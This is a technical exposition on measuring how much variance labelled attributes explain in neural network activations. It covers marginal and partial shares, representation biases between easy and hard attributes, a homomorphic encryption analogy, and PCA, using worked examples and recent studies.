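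When every combination of attributes occurs equally often, as in the original four-unit example, each attribute's two shares are equal. They differ in the version where every probe item comes from category A, because the target item's category and the match then coincide. Each explains 45% of the variance, but both have a partial share of zero because neither adds anything once the regression includes the other. The analyst can't tell from these trials whether the 45% goes with the category, the match or both.

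*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) gives an example from image generation. A diffusion transformer is a network that produces a picture from a text prompt by removing noise from a random image in steps. The researchers trained such networks on prompts like "red square above and to the left of blue circle". A pretrained text encoder, T5, turned each word of the prompt into a vector of 4,096 numbers that depends on the whole prompt. The researchers analysed the vector for the second shape word ("circle" in this prompt), using 264 prompts and three attributes. The chance levels in the last column follow from the formula above.

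| Attribute | Values | Marginal share | Partial share | Partial eta-squared | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape of second object | 6 | 57.8% | 43.9% | 63.6% | 1.9% |
| Spatial relation | 8 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 32.4% | 2.7% |
| Shape of first object | 3 | 18.9% | 5.0% | 16.6% | 0.8% |

Together the three attributes explain 74.9% of the variance. Their marginal shares add up to 88.7% because they count some of this variance twice. Their partial shares leave out that variance, which is 13.9% of the total, so they add up to only 61.0%.

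The spatial relation has the same share in both columns because each relation occurs equally often with every pair of objects. The share for the first object's shape drops from 18.9% to 5.0% because the two shapes in a prompt always differ, so the first shape gives information about the second. If the first is a triangle, for example, the second must be a circle or a square.

The size of the drop follows from the same constraint. The regression assigns each second shape a vector measured from the average of the three, so the three vectors add up to zero. When the first shape is a triangle, the second must be a circle or a square, and the average of their vectors is minus half the triangle vector. A vector half as long contributes a quarter of the variance, so a quarter of the variance due to the second shape is also attributed to the first. In a version of the analysis that treated the second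 object's colour and shape as separate attributes, the second shape had a partial share of 37.5%. This is the three quarters of its effect that the first shape can't predict, so the full effect is about 50% of the total variance. A quarter of that, 12.5%, accounts for most of the first shape's marginal share of 18.9%.

Correlated attributes can also hide each other's effects. If the vectors for the first shape were half as long as those for the second shape and pointed the same way, the two effects would cancel in the category centres. The first shape would then have a marginal share of zero but a positive partial share. Wang and colleagues interpret the gap between the two shares as overlap in what the attributes explain, but a small gap does not guarantee that the attributes are unrelated.

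The attributes explained 73.2% of the variance when the second object's colour and shape had separate labels, and 74.9% when each combination of colour and shape had its own label. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is the variance explained by the interaction between the second object's colour and its shape.

### Partial eta-squared

Partial eta-squared leaves the variance explained by the other attributes out of the denominator:

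partial eta-squared = variance the attribute adds / (variance the attribute adds + residual variance)

For the spatial relation, partial eta-squared is 12.1 / (12.1 + 25.1), or about 32%. It measures the size of the attribute's effect relative to the variance that the model leaves unexplained. It isn't a share of the total variance, which is why the three values in the table can add up to 113%. Reading 32% as a share would overestimate the spatial relation almost threefold. In the four-unit example, with match included as an attribute, match explains 5% of the variance but has a partial eta-squared of 1/(1 + 6) = 14%. In a balanced design, adding an attribute that explains some of the residual raises the partial eta-squared of all the others, although their effects on the activations stay the same.

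All three attributes have a p-value of 0.0099, the minimum for 100 shuffles. The variance each attribute explains is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the identical p-values can't be used to rank the attributes, whose partial shares range from 5.0% to 43.9%.

A small learned network converts T5's vectors before they reach the main part of the image network. After this conversion, the spatial relation had the largest partial share, at 21.3%, while the second shape had fallen from 37.5% to 14.9%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network amplifies the relation, which is needed to place the objects. But a share also rises when other sources of variance shrink, so the percentages alone are not enough to establish this.

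### Attributes nested inside each other

Sometimes one attribute fully determines another. For example, every token belongs to one word category, so adding the category to a regression that already includes the token can't improve it. The category's partial share is therefore zero, even if the categories' centres lie far apart. In such cases, the analyst can split the variance level by level instead.

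In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) measured how much variance token categories explain in 14 language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. He labelled each activation vector in the second-to-last layer with the token that came next in the text, and sorted the tokens into ten broad categories. The total sum of squares then has three parts: the spread of category centres around the overall average, of token centres around their category's centre, and of individual vectors around their token's centre. In 13 of the models, the categories accounted for 4–12% of the variance, differences between tokens in the same category for 4–13%, and variation between contexts with the same next token for 79–91%. In GPT-2 XL, which Abrahao treats as a degenerate case, the categories accounted for 28%. The category share did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

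The categories came from k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters to minimise the within-group sum. Labels found this way will beat shuffled labels even on data without real categories, so shuffling is not a fair test of labels derived from the activations. Abrahao and others had reported that such clusters separated the activations hundreds of times better than shuffled ones did. Abrahao then ran the same procedure on random clouds of points with the same variances and correlations as the token centres but no linguistic structure. The real clusters were only 1.1 to 1.75 times better separated than the clusters in these clouds. He considers this a strict baseline, since the real categories help to shape those correlations. Labels from outside the activations, such as parts of speech, can be fairly tested by shuffling, and with them Abrahao found broadly the same division of variance.

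### Shares within one dimension

An analyst can also calculate the share separately for each unit or direction. In the four-unit example, match explains 100% of the variance of unit 3 but only 5% of the total variance, because unit 3 holds 1/20 of the total. Averaging the four units' shares, weighted by each unit's variance, gives the same 5%. The unweighted average is 25%, which is also the share of the total after standardising.

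In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used this version on 162 image networks. They showed each network 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object and summarised the similarities between its activation vectors with 50 dimensions. For each dimension, they calculated how much of the variance in the photographs' values the kind of object explained. They also scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. The kind of object explained about 78% of the variance in the tenth of dimensions that reappeared most consistently and about 29% in the tenth that reappeared least consistently. The chance level was 8.3%.

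A dimension is not necessarily important to the whole representation just because a categorical attribute explains much of its variance. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the similarities between photographs. The dimensions common to many networks, which were mostly those organised by kind of object, mattered no more by this measure than the others.

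### The strength of a variable's code

A joint regression offers another measure, different from both the marginal and the partial share. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a small transformer on invented sentences of 32 tokens. A tree of hidden variables generates each sentence by expanding one symbol into two, each of those into two more, and so on for five levels. The tree has 63 variables, including the tokens, and each takes one of 32 values. The researchers regressed the activations at each layer and position on one-hot codes for all 63 variables at once. They defined the strength of a variable's code as the variance of its own term in the regression, divided by the total variance of the activations.

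For the vectors of Wang and colleagues, this definition would give the second shape a strength of about 50%, compared with a marginal share of 51.4% and a partial share of 37.5%. Strength excludes what other variables contribute to the category centres, unlike the marginal share, but includes the part of a variable's effect that other variables could have predicted, unlike the partial share. The strengths of correlated variables don't necessarily add up to the variance they explain together.

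In the first layer of the transformer, the current token dominated at odd positions, with a strength of 87–100%, and the hidden variable behind the last two tokens dominated at even positions, with a strength of 89–99%. In the third layer, several variables overlapped, and the part of the activations that no sum of separate effects could explain grew to as much as 45% at some positions.

In the transformer too, a variable's strength did not always match how well it could be decoded. In the third layer, a linear decoder could perfectly recover one variable that governs eight tokens, although its code held less than about 10% of the variance. Wherever the network encoded two symbols, a decoder could also partly recover the variable that generated them, with an R² of 11–23%, because the variable is correlated with those symbols. The joint regression assigns the variable no strength in such a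 case, because the other labels already account for the activations.

Cagnetta and Acevedo varied the amount of data to rule out spurious codes. With 32 possible values and 262,144 sentences, a variable with no code still appears to explain 31/262,144, or about 0.01%, of the residual variance. That share quadruples when the analyst uses a quarter of the sentences, while the share explained by a real code stays the same. They reported only strengths that changed by less than a factor of two in this test.

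### Shares from distances

The sums of squares can be calculated from the distances between items, without their coordinates. The total sum of squares is the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of items, divided by the number of items. Applying the same rule within each category and adding the results gives the within-group sum. In the four-unit example, without the noise in unit 4, the squared distance between the average vectors of two kinds of trial is 20 if they share a probe category, 40 if they share a target category and 52 if they share neither. The four kinds of trial form two pairs of each sort, so the total is 224/4 = 56. The sum within the probe categories is 20/2 + 20/2 = 20. The probe item's category therefore accounts for the other 36, or 64%, which matches the 9 out of 14 calculated from the variances.

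The analyst can now substitute another measure of distance, such as one based on the angle between vectors. Wang and colleagues describe this version, called distance-based redundancy analysis, and their marginal and partial shares can be calculated with it too. However, because it uses distances rather than coordinates, it provides no category centres to inspect or add to a network's activations. Some measures of distance also don't correspond to straight-line distances in any space, so a sum of squares calculated from them can be negative.

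### What the measure assumes

The most basic assumption is that the analyst has chosen the right labels. The regression attributes variance to a label even when the network encodes something that merely correlates with it, and anything the network encodes that the labels omit ends up in the residual. Wang and colleagues' attributes left 25% of the variance unexplained. T5 gives the same output every time it processes the same prompt, so this remainder can't be random noise and must come from interactions between attributes or from details of the prompts that the labels leave out. Abrahao similarly argues that the large variance within each token is stored information about the context.

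The regression also assumes that the attributes' effects are additive unless the analyst includes interactions. Including every combination of values removes this assumption but multiplies the number of categories. Ten attributes with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and with 2,000 items the chance level would be 51%.

Finally, the measure detects only differences between category averages. Suppose a unit's activation is +5 on half of the items in category A, −5 on the other half, and 0 on every item in category B. Both averages are zero, so the category explains none of the variance, even though the size of the activation separates A from B perfectly. Comparing the variance within each category reveals this kind of difference, since here it is 25 in A and 0 in B.

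## Why some attributes take up more variance than others

A network can compute two attributes equally well and still encode one with ten times as much variance as the other. Lampinen and colleagues found this in 2024, in experiments designed to give every attribute the same role. They changed one property at a time and found that an attribute's share of the variance depended on how hard it was to compute, when the network learned it, how common it was, how many values it had and where its answer came in the output.

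### An easy and a hard attribute

The basic network has 32 binary inputs, four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and two outputs. One output should equal the value of a single input, which is the easy attribute. The other should indicate whether the sum of four other inputs is odd (the sum modulo 2), which is the hard attribute. The remaining inputs are random and irrelevant. The paper's appendix describes the main runs slightly differently, with 64 inputs and the easy attribute copied onto four of them. The results followed the same pattern with a single copy.

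*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) describes the sum modulo 2, also called parity, as a long-standing hard case for gradient-based training. Changing any one of the four inputs flips the answer, so knowing three of them still gives only a 50% chance of guessing the answer. Training therefore has no partly right answer to improve in small steps.

The networks reached perfect accuracy on new items for both attributes. In the last hidden layer, the easy attribute explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. Both attributes have two equally common values, so the variance each explains is proportional to the squared distance between its two category centres. With a tenfold gap in variance, the easy attribute's centres are about three times as far apart. The output layer can compensate for the smaller distance by using weights about three times as large for the hard attribute.

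The networks learned the easy attribute almost at once. Even before training, a linear decoder could recover it from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. But the variance explained by the easy attribute kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, and grew most while they were improving on the hard attribute. In one network that the researchers examined unit by unit, the units that had carried the most information about the easy attribute came to carry the most about the hard one, and training amplified both signals in them.

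The share of variance an attribute explained also depended on what else the network was learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on four attributes at once, adding easy attributes reduced the variance that the harder ones explained, while adding hard attributes increased the share explained by the easier ones.

### Training order

Networks normally learn easy attributes first, so the gap in variance explained could come from the order of learning rather than from difficulty itself. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on one attribute until they had mastered it and then added the other. Starting with the easy attribute made little difference, while starting with the hard one narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the hard attribute came first, it initially explained more variance, but the easy one overtook it soon after the networks began to learn the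 easy one.

The same attribute can take up different shares of the variance in two networks that behave identically, because of their training history. An analyst who sees only the finished network can't tell how much of an attribute's share is due to that history.

### Several ways to represent a nonlinear attribute

Part of the remaining gap comes from the measure. The easy attribute is linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the inputs can compute it. Parity is nonlinear, so a network has to compute intermediate results first, and several different sets of them would work.

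The simplest case is the parity of two inputs, X and Y, known as exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is on. A network can compute it by subtracting the output of a unit for "both" from that of a unit for "X or Y", or by adding the outputs of a unit for "only X" and a unit for "only Y".

| X, Y | XOR | "X or Y" | "Both" | "Only X" | "Only Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
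| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The units for "X or Y" and "both" have the same activations for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), so they don't record which input was on. The units for "only X" and "only Y" do record it, but they have the same activations for (0, 0) as for (1, 1). Each pair loses information that the other keeps, so no function, linear or not, can convert either pair's activations into the other's. By contrast, all the simple ways of encoding a linear attribute are linear transformations of each other.

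Each unit in the table has a variance of 3/16, or 0.1875, so either pair has a total variance of 0.375. The XOR label explains 0.125 of that, or a third. The other two thirds also come from computing XOR, but a regression on the XOR label doesn't explain them. If a unit copies a single input, however, the label for that input explains all of its variance.

A natural intermediate step in computing the parity of four binary inputs is to add them up, which gives a number from 0 to 4. The average sum is 2 for both the odd and the even cases, so the parity label explains none of the variance of a unit that encodes the sum.

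Lampinen and colleagues also counted such intermediate results by using the regression with a separate label for each of the 16 input patterns. The gap remained when the networks had learned both attributes together, but disappeared when they had learned the hard attribute first. In some of the latter cases, the hard attribute's patterns explained slightly more variance than the easy attribute. The researchers conclude that learning order and the variety of possible representations together explain the gap.

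That conclusion needs some caution, because the 16 labels also capture traces of the four inputs that the network doesn't use. In an untrained network, which can't yet compute parity, these labels explain more variance than the easy attribute does. Some of the variance that closes the gap may therefore be unrelated to computing the hard attribute.

### Prevalence

In the basic experiment, each attribute was present in half of the items. Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on four attributes at once, two easy and two hard. One easy and one hard attribute were each present in 50% of the items, and the other two were each present in 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rare attributes explained less variance than the common ones of equal difficulty. The researchers suggest that a common attribute in effect receives more weight updates, so the network learns it earlier.

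Part of this difference comes from how often each attribute occurs, as in the four-unit example when 90% of the probe items came from one category. For a fixed distance between the two category centres, the variance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of items that have the attribute. The test items had the same proportions as the training items, so the rare attribute would explain only 36% as much variance as the common one even if a network encoded both equally strongly. Measuring both on balanced items would show how much of the difference comes from training.

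Frequency may also explain part of the effect of difficulty. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may be biased towards frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent. In the basic experiment, odd and even sums are equally common, but each of the 16 patterns that produce them occurs in one item in 16, while each value of the easy input occurs in half the items. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate difficulty from frequency.

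### Output position and number of values

Other causes appeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers with two halves. The encoder reads the whole input, and the output half then produces the answers one after another. (Engineers call the output half a decoder, but it is unrelated to the decoders that predict attributes from activations.)

In one set of experiments, the transformer had to answer eight questions about separate parts of a 40-letter string. Some asked whether a part exactly matched a target, others whether all but one of its letters matched, and the hardest asked whether the number of matching letters was odd. The researchers created 128 datasets with the questions in random order. Just before each answer, simpler attributes explained more variance than complex ones, as in the basic network. Attributes that came earlier in the output also generally explained more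 variance than later ones, though position made little difference in the encoder.

The comparison between positions is less direct than the one in the basic network, where both attributes had shares of the same total variance. In the output half, the researchers measured each attribute at the step where the transformer output it, so each share is a fraction of a different total. An attribute could have a smaller share at a later step just because the activations there contain more variance from other sources.

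Attributes with more possible values explained more variance in transformers trained on English sentences from a small artificial grammar. The transformers had to report which noun played a particular role, whether it was singular or plural, whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative, and whether it was in the present or past tense. Just before the output, the identity of the nouns explained much more variance than whether they were singular or plural, and the three-valued tone of the sentence explained more than its two-valued tense. Lampinen and colleagues find this reasonable, because every possible value has its own output unit and the last layer has to keep all the values apart.

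Geometry accounts for some of this effect. If an attribute has *K* equally common values, and every pair of category centres lies the same distance *d* apart, the variance it explains is:

½(1 − 1/*K*)*d*²

This gives 0.25*d*² for two values, 0.33*d*² for three and 0.45*d*² for ten, and it is always below 0.5*d*². So at equal spacing, having more values can at most double the variance. If one attribute has more than twice the variance of another, its centres are also further apart.

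### Exceptions

The gap between easy and hard attributes was robust in fully connected networks like the basic one. It was larger in deeper networks and in those that started with smaller weights, but the width had little effect. Other architectures and training methods produced exceptions.

Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape, each with ten possible values. Colour was the easiest to learn, since a single pixel of the object reveals it, and shape took the longest. Colour explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, but shape explained the most in ResNets. A ResNet has residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output so that information can bypass the block. Early in training, colour briefly explained the most variance in ResNets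 too, but shape soon overtook it.

The researchers suggest that residual connections may favour attributes that depend on a large area of the image. The connections alone can't be the cause, because fully connected networks with residual connections still had the usual gap. Shape's advantage in the ResNets also depended on the task. It shrank when the researchers reduced the ten values to two. When they also added two irrelevant objects to each image, colour and texture explained more variance than shape.

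Transformers that processed nested brackets were another exception. They received balanced strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and had to report several properties, including the type of the first bracket and the maximum depth of nesting. The type of the first bracket, which can be identified without analysing the structure, explained the most variance just before the output. In the encoder, maximum depth explained the most, even after the researchers controlled for string length. An analyst could therefore reach opposite conclusions from two parts of the same network. In transformers trained on English sentences, sentence structure also explained the most variance in the encoder.

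Because the bracket transformers did not learn every attribute perfectly, Lampinen and colleagues could check whether a network's accuracy on an attribute was related to how much variance the attribute explained. They saw no clear relationship across training runs, but accuracy varied little between runs, so they could have missed a weak one.

The remaining exception depended on how the researchers trained the basic network. Dropout, a common technique, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Without dropout, every optimizer they tested produced the usual gap. With moderate dropout, plain gradient descent still produced it, but with the popular optimizer Adam and several others, the hard attribute explained slightly more variance than the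 easy one.

This reversal occurred only at the end of training. The easy attribute still explained more variance when the networks were 90–95% accurate on the hard one. With dropout, transformers trained on the letter strings kept the usual pattern even at over 99% accuracy. Extrapolating from very small networks, Lampinen and colleagues expect large models to resemble the earlier stages of their experiments, because developers rarely train large models to full convergence.

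### Evidence from larger networks

Researchers can't give every attribute the same role in a network trained on natural images or text, so the evidence from such networks is less direct. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They extracted 10,000 directions from its last hidden layer, about five times as many as it has units. They then used linear decoders to measure how much information about each direction was available at successive layers:

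complexity = 1 − average information available across layers

A direction has low complexity if a decoder can recover it from the early layers, and high complexity if a decoder can recover it only from layers near the end of the network. The simple directions responded to things like sky, sea, lines and watermarks, and the complex ones to whiskers and insect legs. Complex directions tended to appear later in training; the correlation between complexity and time of appearance was nearly 0.5.

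Fel and colleagues measured a direction's importance by its average contribution to the network's score for a class, where the contribution is the direction's value multiplied by its weight. Importance and complexity were unrelated after one pass through the training data, but after 90 passes simple directions were generally more important than complex ones. The most important directions also became simpler during training, meaning that decoders could recover them from earlier layers.

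These results fit the experiments on small networks, but they don't test the same claim. In the small networks, the easy attribute explained more variance although it was no more important. In the ResNet50, simple directions contributed more to the decisions. Those directions may be more useful for recognising objects, or the network may rely on them more than their usefulness justifies. Fel and colleagues' measure can't distinguish between these explanations. It also grows with the size of a direction's values unless the weights compensate, so it isn't fully independent of variance.

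The best evidence for language models concerns prevalence. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they tested whether a single linear transformation could approximate how the model gets from the subject ("Miles Davis") to the answer ("trumpet"). They scored each transformation by how often using it to edit the subject's activations made the model give a different answer that they had chosen.

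This score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers occurred together in the training text. The average score exceeded 0.9 once they had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which the researchers had checkpoints from different stages of training, reaching the threshold mattered regardless of when it happened. Prevalence affects whether a model encodes a kind of fact in a simple linear form. Merullo and colleagues did not measure shares of variance, and they compared existing facts instead of changing how often the facts appeared.

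Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, controlled the training data by training small transformers on invented facts about people's births and deaths, written in two artificial languages. All the transformers recalled facts with over 99% accuracy in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. At an early stage of training, the transformers that did poorly in the other language had similar activation vectors for sentences in the same language, whether or not the sentences expressed the same fact.

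The researchers identified two causes. The first is how informative the language is. Some cities and years were more common in one language than in the other, so the transformer could use the language to help predict them before it had learned the facts. Adding facts that increased this imbalance made recall across languages worse, and adding the same number of facts that reduced it made recall better. The second is how easy the language is to recognise. Transformers that processed text letter by letter transferred facts better when both languages used lower case than when one of them used capitals.

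The language remained encoded in the activations after the transformers had learned the facts and it was no longer useful. An attribute can take up a large part of a representation because it was easy to extract and useful early on. Encoding the language also did harm here, because it kept facts in separate forms for each language. Blum and colleagues looked for signs of this effect in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The models' answers were more consistent between English and another language when the two shared more vocabulary, with an average correlation of 0.69. Languages that share vocabulary are often similar in other ways, so this result is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

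An attribute learned early can lose influence later in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked learned directions in the language model Pythia-1B between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Among the directions it examined, those for low-level patterns faded, while detectors of grammatical categories emerged and grew stronger. Unlike the network in the basic experiment, which had to keep outputting the easy attribute until the end of training, a language model can replace a crude early pattern with a better one.

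### Effects on later learning

The differences in variance affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of networks that had learned both the easy and the hard attribute. The new label agreed with each attribute equally often, so both were equally useful for predicting it. They then tested the classifiers on items where only one attribute predicted the label.

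When neither attribute reliably predicted the label, the classifiers relied on both equally. As both became more reliable predictors, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. Linear and nonlinear classifiers gave similar results.

Gradient updates are a likely explanation. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so weights on a strong signal grow faster. If the easy attribute predicts the label almost perfectly, the classifier soon makes few errors, and the gradients become too small to increase the weights on the hard attribute much. If neither attribute is reliable, errors persist and the classifier keeps learning from both. The same process could occur inside a single network, where later layers learn from the activations of earlier ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may help explain why networks often rely on simple cues that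 fail in new situations.

### The dispute over the word "bias"

Lampinen and colleagues called these differences biases in 2024. In their 2025 perspective, *Representation biases*, they discuss the objection that the activations accurately reflect how the network works and so aren't biased. On this view, the activations differ because easy and hard attributes require different computations, and the differences in variance affect both later learning and how much the activations must change to alter an output.

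The objection also bears on the claim that the attributes have equal roles, which is true only because the 2024 definition of a role leaves out the steps needed to compute an attribute's value. If those steps were included, the hard attribute would have a different role. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that including them is reasonable, but argued that this would change the terminology and not the results.

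They have some sympathy with the objection, but reply that the analyst's conclusions are biased whatever one calls the activations. The top principal components of the basic network separate only the values of the easy attribute, and plots made with t-SNE, a nonlinear method, also obscure the hard attribute once there are several easy ones. Similarity comparisons can make a network that computes both attributes look almost the same as one that computes only the easy one. An analyst who relied on these methods could miss half of what the network does. A whole field that relied on them could develop a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the attributes that are easiest to detect.

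Variance is a reasonable guide to which attribute a new classifier will learn from the activations, but a poor guide to which attributes the network outputs, because the basic network outputs both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues accordingly hold that high-variance attributes do play an important part in what these networks compute, and that the danger is an incomplete account more than a false one. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly warns that changing a small component of the activations can have a large effect on behaviour.

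Ignoring variance and treating all directions as equally important would not solve the problem, because most of the weight would go to directions that don't affect the outputs. The last hidden layer of the basic network has 64 units but feeds only two outputs, each of which depends on one weighted sum of the units. At most two of the layer's 64 independent directions can therefore affect the outputs.

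The bias is also difficult to correct. Closing the gap in the basic network required training it on the hard attribute first and knowing which four inputs that attribute depends on. Someone analysing a large language model can't retrain it in a different order and doesn't have a complete list of the attributes it computes.

### Homomorphic encryption

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how much a system's computations can differ from what can be read from its representations. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer perform calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as performing the calculation on the original data.

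For example, in a simplified version of a scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010, the secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit (0 or 1), one adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. The bit 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714 or 1 + 10 + 404 = 415. To decrypt a number, one divides it by 101 and takes the remainder, which removes the multiple of the key. If the remainder is odd, the bit is 1. The remainders for 714 and 415 are 7 and 11, both odd, so both numbers stand for 1.

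Adding the encrypted numbers gives 1,129. The remainder is 18, which is even and so stands for 0, the correct sum of 1 and 1 modulo 2. Multiplying them gives 296,310. The remainder is 77, which is odd and so stands for 1, the correct product. A computer can combine these two operations to do any calculation on bits, including computing the hard attribute in the basic experiment, while keeping every bit encrypted.

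The hidden bit explains almost none of the variance in the encrypted numbers, because it changes a number by only 1, while the random multiple of the key changes it by hundreds. A linear decoder would also fail to recover the bit. Yet the whole calculation depends on the hidden bits, so a low share of variance, or even a failed decoder, can't prove that a system does not use an attribute.

The method requires a lot of computation, which limits what we can infer about neural networks from this example. In the simplified scheme, the remainders grow with every operation, from 7 and 11 to 77 after one multiplication. Once a remainder passes 101, decryption can give the wrong answer. Practical schemes need very large numbers and extra steps to control this growth, which makes them slow. Lampinen and colleagues note that such computation is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar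 practical constraints may favour simpler representations in trained networks and brains.

Sensitivity to small errors may be one such constraint. For example, changing 714 to 715 turns the hidden 1 into a 0. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) mathematically analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. They found that two such networks can compute the same function with dissimilar representations. A network can perform well on new items, or be robust to noise in its inputs, without its representations being tied to the task. But a network that is robust to noise in its weights must use representations specific to the task, which leaves much less room for arbitrary codes.

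## Projecting activations onto principal components and other linear axes

To visualise a layer with hundreds of units, analysts choose a few axes, calculate each item's position along them and plot the positions. Principal component analysis (PCA), one of the most widely used methods, finds the axes along which the activations vary most, without using the items' labels. Other methods use the labels to find axes that separate categories.

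### How principal component analysis works

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines the first principal component as the direction that captures the most variance. Each later component is the direction perpendicular to all earlier ones that captures the most remaining variance.

To find these directions, the analyst starts from the centred activation matrix, *X*. With *n* items, the covariance matrix is:

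*C* = *X*ᵀ*X* / *n*

The diagonal of *C* holds the variance of each unit. The entry for two different units is the average product of their centred activations, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of *C*, the directions that multiplication by *C* stretches without turning:

*Cv* = λ*v*

The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along *v*. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so each component's share is its eigenvalue divided by that total. Adding up the shares from the first component onwards gives the cumulative variance explained. An item's score on a component is the sum of its centred activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of *v*.

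In the four-unit example, no two units are correlated. The covariance matrix has 9, 4, 1 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each principal component lies along a single unit's axis.

| Component | Direction | What varies along it | Share | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unit 1 | Probe item's category | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | Unit 4 | Noise | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | Unit 2 | Target item's category | 20% | 95% |
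| 4 | Unit 3 | Match | 5% | 100% |

A plot of the first two components keeps 75% of the variance. It shows two bands of points, one for each category of probe item, and noise spreads the points along each band. Trials with different target categories overlap. Matching and non-matching trials also overlap, so the plot doesn't show which answer the network has to give.

PCA can also recover signals that are spread over several units. Suppose one unit carried the sum of units 1 and 3, and another carried their difference, both divided by √2. Each would have a variance of 5, and their covariance would be 4. The eigenvectors are the sum and difference of the two new units, which recover the original signals, with eigenvalues of 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 − 4 = 1. This works because the signals are uncorrelated and have different variances. If both had a variance of 9, every direction in their plane would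 have the same variance, and chance differences between items would determine which axes PCA returned, so a component could be an even mixture of two attributes.

### What the first components leave out

The networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained on an easy and a hard attribute have the same problem as the four-unit example. In one demonstration, they kept only the top few principal components of a network's activations. With two components, the network still had perfect accuracy on the easy attribute, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components and kept the rest, accuracy on the easy attribute fell first.

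They also plotted the first six components of networks trained on the hard attribute and between one and four easy ones. With one easy attribute, the hard one separated along the third component. Each additional easy attribute pushed it one component further, so with four it appeared only on the sixth. If that pattern continued, the hard attribute would appear at about the 102nd component in a network with 100 easy ones. The researchers expect that in realistic networks, which may use hundreds or thousands of attributes, the easy ones would obscure some important but complex ones in any typical plot.

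### How many components to keep

A common rule is to keep enough components to reach a share of the variance set by convention, such as 70% or 95%. In the four-unit example, a 95% threshold keeps three components and discards the one that encodes the match.

SOCR, an online statistics resource at the University of Michigan, lists three more systematic ways to choose how many components to keep: parallel analysis, the broken-stick rule and cross-validated reconstruction. Parallel analysis shuffles each unit's activations separately, which destroys the correlations between units, and keeps the components that hold more variance than their counterparts in the shuffled data. The broken-stick rule compares the components' shares of the variance with the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at random. Cross-validated reconstruction hides some activations, predicts them from the others with different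 numbers of components, and uses the number with the smallest error.

None of these methods would keep any component in the four-unit example. Its units are uncorrelated, so shuffling them makes no systematic difference, and no unit helps a linear method to predict another. The first component explains 45% of the variance, less than the 52% expected for the longest piece of a stick broken at random into four. The methods are designed to find variation that units share, which is often a good way to separate signal from noise in a large layer, but they do not measure whether a component affects the output.

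Counting components is more informative when a theory predicts the number. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes. Each token combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data marked them as separate. Tracking one process takes two dimensions, so a network that tracks the processes separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracks every combination of their states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

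During training, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell to about 10. If the networks had represented the processes jointly, they would have needed 135. The main networks had only 120 dimensions, too few for a joint representation, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results. The count is good evidence that the networks mostly tracked the processes separately, but it does not show what the last 5% of the variance encodes.

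### Axes that use labels

The simplest axis that uses labels is the difference between two category centres, *g*_A − *g*_B. In the four-unit example, the difference between the matching and non-matching centres is (0, 0, 2, 0), which points along unit 3. Projecting the trials onto this axis separates every matching trial from every non-matching one, although the axis accounts for only 5% of the variance.

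The difference of means works less well when another attribute also varies along it. Suppose the probe item's category affected unit 2 as well, adding 3 for A and subtracting 3 for B:

| Probe item | Target item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 2 − unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | +3 | +5 | +2 |
| A | B | +3 | +1 | −2 |
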